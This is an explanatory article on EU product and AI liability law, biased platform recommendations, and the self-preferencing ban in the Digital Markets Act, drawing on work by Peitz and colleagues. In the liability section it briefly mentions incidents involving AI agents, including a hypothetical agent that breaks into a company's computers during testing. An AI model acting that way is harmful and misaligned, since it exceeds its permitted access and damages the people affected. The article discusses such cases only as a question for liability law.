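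Andrea Bertolini took the opposite position in a 2025 study for the Parliament, recommending strict liability for high-risk AI. By then the EU had a legal definition of high-risk AI, so lawmakers no longer had to write one, though the existing definition may not suit liability law.

### Safety rules and the AI Act

The definition comes from the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets safety and other requirements for AI systems before and during use. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, a month after the CERRE report appeared. Buiten and colleagues want both safety rules of this kind, which apply before anyone gets hurt, and liability, which takes effect afterwards. Under EU safety law, a product that follows European technical standards is already presumed safe. Similar standards for AI could help courts decide which failure rates and design flaws are acceptable.

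Botero Arcila likewise argues that risk regulation is not enough and that liability should complement it. Liability can also cover risks that regulators overlooked, as long as firms that meet the standards can still be held liable.

The high-risk category is less useful as a trigger for strict liability. Buiten and colleagues' 2022 paper discusses the part of the proposal that covers AI in products that need a safety check by an outside body. The final Act also lists uses such as screening job applicants, where the main concern is discrimination. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner would usually fall outside the category, although it can burn down a house. The paper's economic argument favours strict liability where courts cannot judge whether enough care was taken. The high-risk category determines who must document and test a system, so it need not cover the same cases.

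### What the EU adopted

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a new Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive. Buiten and colleagues evaluate both proposals in the 2023 journal version of their article. Only the Product Liability Directive became law, in 2024, as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. The table compares that directive with what the authors recommended in 2021 and 2022.

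| Issue | The authors' advice | The 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Cover it, however the user obtains it | Covers it, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
| Updates | Consider liability for missing safety updates, with a clear time limit | Producer liable while it controls the product; claims normally expire after ten years |
| Learning after sale | Clarify the producer's duties | Ability to keep learning counts when a court judges safety |
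| Defect | Set an acceptable failure rate for the fleet | Safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires; no failure rate |
| Proof | Lower the standard without reversing the burden | Victim keeps the burden, with disclosure of evidence and several presumptions |
| Unforeseeable defects | Clarify the producer's defence | Keeps the defence, but countries may remove it under certain conditions |
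| Operators | Fault-based liability, strict only in some sectors | Not covered, unless they substantially modify the product |
| Autonomy labels | Introduce them | None |

The directive matches the advice of Buiten and colleagues most closely on software and updates. This is not evidence that they caused the change. A 2019 expert group report for the Commission, which they cite, had already recommended covering software.

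The directive goes somewhat further than the authors did on proof. A court must presume a defect if the producer refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the producer must then disprove it. For a complicated AI system, this can come close to the reversal of the burden of proof that the authors opposed.

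The European Union kept expected safety as its general test for defects. Courts could use failure rates to apply it but are not required to. The directive partly addresses Wagner's worry by not treating a product as defective just because a better one exists.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Each country has to write the new rules into its own law by that date, and Austria was late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that consultation on the Austrian draft ended on 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Where a country is late, victims generally cannot rely on the new directive against a private company and depend on the old national law, which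 courts must interpret in line with the new directive as far as they can.

### The gap left by the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued under national fault-based rules, including those who sued operators. According to the blog EU Law Analysis (2023), courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed the causal link. Defendants could have rebutted either presumption.

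This resembles the authors' preference for easier proof over strict liability. It also shared a weakness with their approach, since a victim who received all the evidence and still could not identify a fault would have recovered nothing.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and completed the withdrawal later that year. Claims against operators therefore still depend on national law, as do many claims for discrimination or breaches of privacy, which the new product rules do not cover by themselves.

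The debate resumed in autumn 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reported renewed calls for liability legislation after incidents involving AI agents, some during testing. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the parliamentary groups that usually support the Commission's president disagreed about reviving the rules.

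Such incidents are a difficult case for the authors' sector-by-sector approach. The 2024 directive compensates only natural persons, and only for harm from products that have reached the market or entered service. If an agent breaks into a company's computers while the developer is still testing it, the company cannot claim compensation under the directive. A general-purpose agent also does not belong to any one sector whose rules could impose strict liability. The authors doubted that a general regime was worthwhile if sector rules already covered most high-risk AI, but that argument becomes weaker as general-purpose agents cause more harm.

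## Biased recommendations and self-preferencing on digital platforms

A recommender system is software that uses data about a person and other customers to choose which products to show that person. It can leave buyers worse off even when it works as its owner intends, whereas liability law deals mostly with systems that fail. An online shop stocks more than anyone can inspect, so a good recommendation saves time and may lead to something the buyer would never have found. But the buyer usually can't tell why a product came first, and the owner earns more from some sales than from others. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in 2018 Amazon began to boost items in its search ranking that were more profitable for the company.

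Peitz and his Mannheim colleague Anton Sobolev found that advice can be biased even without the familiar causes, commissions and house brands. In their model, a firm with a single product may do best by recommending it to some people who should not buy it, even though everyone knows the firm does this.

### Why a firm recommends a bad match

The firm sells a product that some people can judge only by using it. "Flexible" buyers know what it is worth to them. "Picky" buyers value it highly if it suits them and little if it doesn't, and before buying they think both are equally likely. The firm can tell from its data which buyers the product suits. It sets one price for everyone who buys on its website and decides how often to recommend the product to picky buyers it doesn't suit. Buyers know the price and how often the firm does this. The firm can also sell through a less convenient channel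 without recommendations, such as a physical shop.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the product is a running shoe that costs the firm €75 a pair. Of 1,000 runners, 600 are flexible and value the shoe at €100. The other 400 are picky. The shoe suits 200 of them, who value it at €120, but not the rest, who value it at €20. Each runner would pay up to €10 to avoid a trip to the physical shop.

| Strategy | Price (€) | Pairs sold | Firm's profit (€) | Runners' net gain (€) | Total (€) |
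|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest recommendations, one price | 100 | 800 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Inflated recommendations, one price | 100 | 850 | 21,250 | 0 | 21,250 |
| Honest recommendations, two channels | 120 online, 90 in the shop | 800 | 18,000 | 0 | 18,000 |

Honest recommendations at one price produce the highest total surplus, because only people who value the shoe above its cost buy it. But the 200 well-matched picky runners pay €20 less than they would be willing to pay, and the firm can't raise the price without losing the flexible runners. It therefore also recommends the shoe to 50 picky runners whom it does not suit. A picky runner who sees the recommendation now has an 80% chance of a good match, so the shoe is worth €100 on average. That equals the price, so the firm sells 50 more pairs without a discount.

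The firm gains €1,250 from this, and runners as a group lose €4,000. Well-matched picky runners still come out €20 ahead, but each of the 50 misdirected runners loses €80. Peitz and Sobolev call recommendations inflated when they lead people to buy something that they value below its cost. In general, the firm recommends the product to a fraction

*β*\* = (*v*ₕ − *v*ₘ) / (*v*ₘ − *v*ₗ)

of badly matched buyers, where *v*ₕ and *v*ₗ are the values of a good and a bad match and *v*ₘ is the value to flexible buyers. In the example, this is 20/80, or a quarter.

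The firm could instead sell to well-matched picky runners online for €120 and to flexible runners in the shop for €90. Since it captures the runners' entire gain either way, it picks the strategy that wastes less. Inflated recommendations lead to 50 sales that each destroy €55 of value, wasting €2,750 in total, while trips to the shop waste €6,000. A larger share of picky runners means more bad sales and fewer trips, and the firm stops inflating its recommendations when more than about 59% of runners are picky.

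The result depends on there being both kinds of buyer and a single price. If every runner were picky, or if the firm could charge the two groups different prices, it would recommend the shoe honestly. The model also assumes that buyers know how often the firm misdirects them. Peitz and Sobolev justify this by imagining a few early customers who report their experiences. Real shoppers may trust a site more than it deserves and lose money on average, so the model may understate the harm.

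### When a marketplace gives the advice

On a marketplace, the seller sets the price, and the marketplace makes the recommendations and takes a share of the seller's profit. Peitz and Sobolev find that this division of roles alone does not change the outcome. The marketplace can threaten to make its recommendations worthless if the seller offers a lower price elsewhere. In the example, the seller could earn €9,000 by selling to flexible runners for €90 on its own website, so the marketplace leaves the seller that amount and keeps €12,250.

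A regulator could require honest recommendations. This works as intended if only 200 of the 1,000 runners are picky. The total rises from €23,125 to €24,500, and €2,000 of the new total goes to well-matched picky runners.

If 400 runners are picky, the rule reduces the total from €21,250 to €18,000. The seller could now charge picky runners €120 on the marketplace and serve flexible runners on its own site. To keep all sales on the marketplace at €100, the marketplace would have to leave the seller about €16,400 of the €20,000 profit. The marketplace earns more by taking the whole €9,000 profit on picky runners and letting flexible runners buy on the seller's less convenient site. With these values, the rule helps when fewer than about 28% of runners are picky, does harm between 28% and 59%, and has no effect above that.

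However, the total includes profits, and the marketplace bears the entire €3,250 loss. Runners gain nothing in this case with or without the rule. Peitz and Sobolev note that in their model the rule never reduces consumer surplus, the buyers' combined net gain. A regulator that cares only about consumers would have no reason to avoid the rule here.

A more complex rule could achieve the best total. With 400 picky runners, the regulator would let the marketplace give informative recommendations only if the seller charged €93.75, and every buyer would gain. But the regulator would need to know the cost of the shoe, what it is worth to each group and how many runners are picky. Capping the marketplace's share of the profit would make inflated recommendations more common, because the marketplace would earn less from honest ones.

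### Informed buyers and rival firms

Bias can also run in the opposite direction. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Biased recommendations and differentially informed consumers*, study buyers who have similar tastes but different knowledge. Some know exactly what the product is worth to them, while others don't know and rely on the seller's advice. The seller would like to charge the two groups different prices but has to set a single price. If that price is below what the product would be worth to uninformed buyers under honest advice, the seller can recommend it too widely and still make the sale. If the price is above that value, only very good matches justify it, so the seller fails to recommend the product to some people who should buy it.

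Competition does not necessarily remove bias from recommendations. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Recommendation Power and Competition*, model two firms with differentiated products and give conditions under which both bias their recommendations. The bias would disappear if the products were less alike, or if one of them left the market.

### Self-preferencing and dual mode

The marketplace in the example sells no shoes of its own, so its bad advice is not self-preferencing. In *The Prohibition of Self-Preferencing in the DMA*, Peitz (2022) calls it an "illusion" to expect that a ban on self-preferencing will necessarily produce recommendations in consumers' best interest. A platform without its own products may still favour the sellers that are best at extracting money from customers.

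The conflict of interest is most direct in dual mode, where a platform hosts other sellers and sells its own products beside them, as Amazon does with AmazonBasics. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2021 would have prohibited dual mode for large platforms, but economists disagree about whether that would help consumers. In a model by Anderson and Bedre-Defolie that Peitz describes, a ban helps consumers only if the platform responds by becoming a pure marketplace. In a model by Hagiu, Teh and Wright, a ban never helps them, because the platform's own products limit what an innovative seller can charge.

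Peitz concludes that a platform in dual mode has the strongest incentive to distort its ranking when it cannot adjust the fee it charges sellers. If it could, it could raise the fee instead, which would make rival products more expensive and bring in revenue. Google, for example, charges nothing for ordinary search results. In 2017, the Commission fined it €2.4 billion under competition law for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. Even the highest-ranked rival service appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results.

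### What Article 6(5) leaves open

Article 6(5) of the DMA prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from third parties. The ban also covers crawling (how a search engine discovers web pages) and indexing (how it stores and organises them). The gatekeeper must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. "Ranking" includes showing a single result, such as a voice assistant's answer or Amazon's Buy Box, the prominent purchase button that Amazon assigns to one seller.

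Peitz accepts that the theoretical case against self-preferencing may look clear when a platform treats equal offers unequally. In 2021, Cabral and colleagues, a panel of economists he quotes, wanted to put the practice on a blacklist. Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer were more cautious in their 2019 report for the Commission. They proposed that, in markets that are especially hard to enter, certain platforms should have to prove that self-preferencing does not exclude rivals in the long run.

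Peitz himself is cautious because it is hard to tell whether two offers are equal. Some buyers care about fast delivery and others don't, so no single ranking is neutral for everyone. A regulator that dictates how a platform works may choose a design that serves consumers badly, particularly in the long term. Article 6(5) could also protect a gatekeeper from new competitors. Sellers may avoid a marketplace if they expect it to demote them later, and the rule protects them from this on a gatekeeper's marketplace but not on a smaller entrant's, which the DMA does not cover.

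In the 2023 version, *How to Apply the Self-Preferencing Prohibition in the DMA*, Peitz says that the Commission must judge what counts as self-preferencing and has discretion over which possible violations to examine. He advises against "mechanistic enforcement" and suggests guidance on the evidence that would justify treating similar offers differently. For example, if Amazon could prove that customers prefer sellers who use its warehouses and delivery, the Commission would have to decide how far that justifies giving those sellers the Buy Box more often.

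Research on the Buy Box supports this caution only in part. Lee and Musolff, as Peitz reports, found that Amazon favoured itself but that consumers benefited, because they tended to prefer Amazon's offers. Hunold, Laitenberger and Thébaudin found that Amazon applied a double standard. It always assigned the Buy Box when it was one of the sellers, but left it empty in 39% of cases where only other firms sold the product. Under the standard it applied to those firms, it would have left the box empty in about 13% of the cases where it was selling. The two findings are compatible, since a platform can apply unequal standards and still direct most people to an offer they like.

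Peitz's approach faces a difficulty because the DMA deliberately excludes an efficiency defence, in which a firm justifies a restriction by its benefits. German competition law, by contrast, lets large platforms justify self-preferencing case by case. Peitz says he does not want to reintroduce the defence in the DMA, only to use economics to decide what the ban covers. But if a gatekeeper may give prominence to its own product because the product is better, it will argue about benefits when the scope of the ban is decided. The distinction matters most if the gatekeeper has to prove that its product is better, since doubtful cases then count against it.

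### A hotel ranking

Hotel booking websites are a good test of how much judgement the ban requires. Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger found that these sites ranked hotels lower when the same rooms were cheaper elsewhere. Peitz considers this self-preferencing because the site favours hotels whose guests are more likely to book through it.

An algorithm can produce this pattern without anyone intending it. Suppose two equally good hotels each attract 100 viewers on a booking site, and 10 of each hotel's viewers decide to stay. The first hotel charges €100 everywhere, so all 10 book through the site. The second charges €100 on the site but €80 on its own page, where 4 of its guests book. The site records 10 bookings for the first hotel and 6 for the second. If it ranks hotels by bookings per viewer, usually a sensible measure of what people want, it puts the more expensive hotel first.

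An algorithm that served guests would take the €80 price into account and move the second hotel up. Peitz points out that the Commission may then have to decide whether it can force a gatekeeper to use such data. He warns that this would be an intervention in the platform's design, but here the existing ranking harms guests. If the ranking were corrected, the site would help people find a room and then lose the booking, so it might raise its fees or invest less in its search tools. The research that Peitz cites does not measure this response. The example therefore supports his view that the Commission needs economic analysis, but it does not support a presumption against acting.

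### How platforms can get around the rules

A ban on one practice may lead a platform to adopt another with the same effect. Peitz describes a "whack-a-mole problem" with caps on sellers' fees, because the platform can impose a charge elsewhere, rely more on advertising or steer customers to more profitable sellers. Several US cities capped the fees that delivery apps charged independent restaurants at 15%. He cites a study by Li and Wang, which found that independent restaurants lost from the caps and that chains, which the caps did not cover, gained. The apps may have responded by promoting the chains.

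The phrase reappears in the title of Peitz's 2023 paper with the legal scholar Jens-Uwe Franck, *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*.

A gatekeeper might also be able to get around the ban on self-preferencing in Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act. It could rank all products by the same criteria but charge every seller, including its own retail division, a high fee. The retail division's fee stays within the company, while independent sellers have to raise their prices or accept lower profits. It is unclear whether Article 6(5) covers this, so Peitz suggests combining it with Article 6(12), which requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access terms for app stores, search engines and social networks. Article 6(12) does not cover online marketplaces, so a high uniform fee there would be harder to challenge. Article 13 also prohibits gatekeepers from circumventing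 their duties, for instance through a misleading interface.

### The Google Search decision

On 23 July 2026, the Commission decided that Google Search does not comply with Article 6(5). It found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, favours its own services in the ranking, including those for comparing products and finding flights, trains and lodging (European Commission, *Case DMA.100193*, 2026). The fine announced that day totalled €890 million (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). It was Google's first penalty under the DMA and also covered restrictions on developers in its Play Store (Stanciuc, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, 2026).

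The decision calls Alphabet's offerings "distinct services", which bears on Peitz's first question about Article 6(5). Google could argue that a box of flights is simply part of a good search result. Peitz suggested asking whether an offer has its own destination, such as an app, and whether other firms independently provide something comparable. Flight and hotel search easily pass the second test, since specialised websites offer both. Google's information boxes about people and places are a harder case.

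A platform can favour its own services whether or not they are better for users. In 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission concluded that Google had adopted its design changes mainly to improve its search results, and that any harm to competitors was incidental. Under the DMA, such a finding would not excuse more favourable treatment.

### Competition in AI markets

Peitz appears to have written little about competition in AI markets. Among his working papers since 2018 listed on RePEc, only the liability paper with Buiten and de Streel mentions AI in its title. His 2026 papers on merger control are *Innovation in EU Merger Control* and two with Volker Nocke and Nicolas Schutz, *Merger Control in a Changing World* and *Merger Control Amid Market Evolutions and Shocks*, and none has AI in its title. His work with Sobolev on recommendations comes closer to the subject because it mentions virtual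 assistants such as Alexa, which typically give a single recommendation. Their model could apply to an AI shopping assistant, but it does not address competition among the firms that develop AI.
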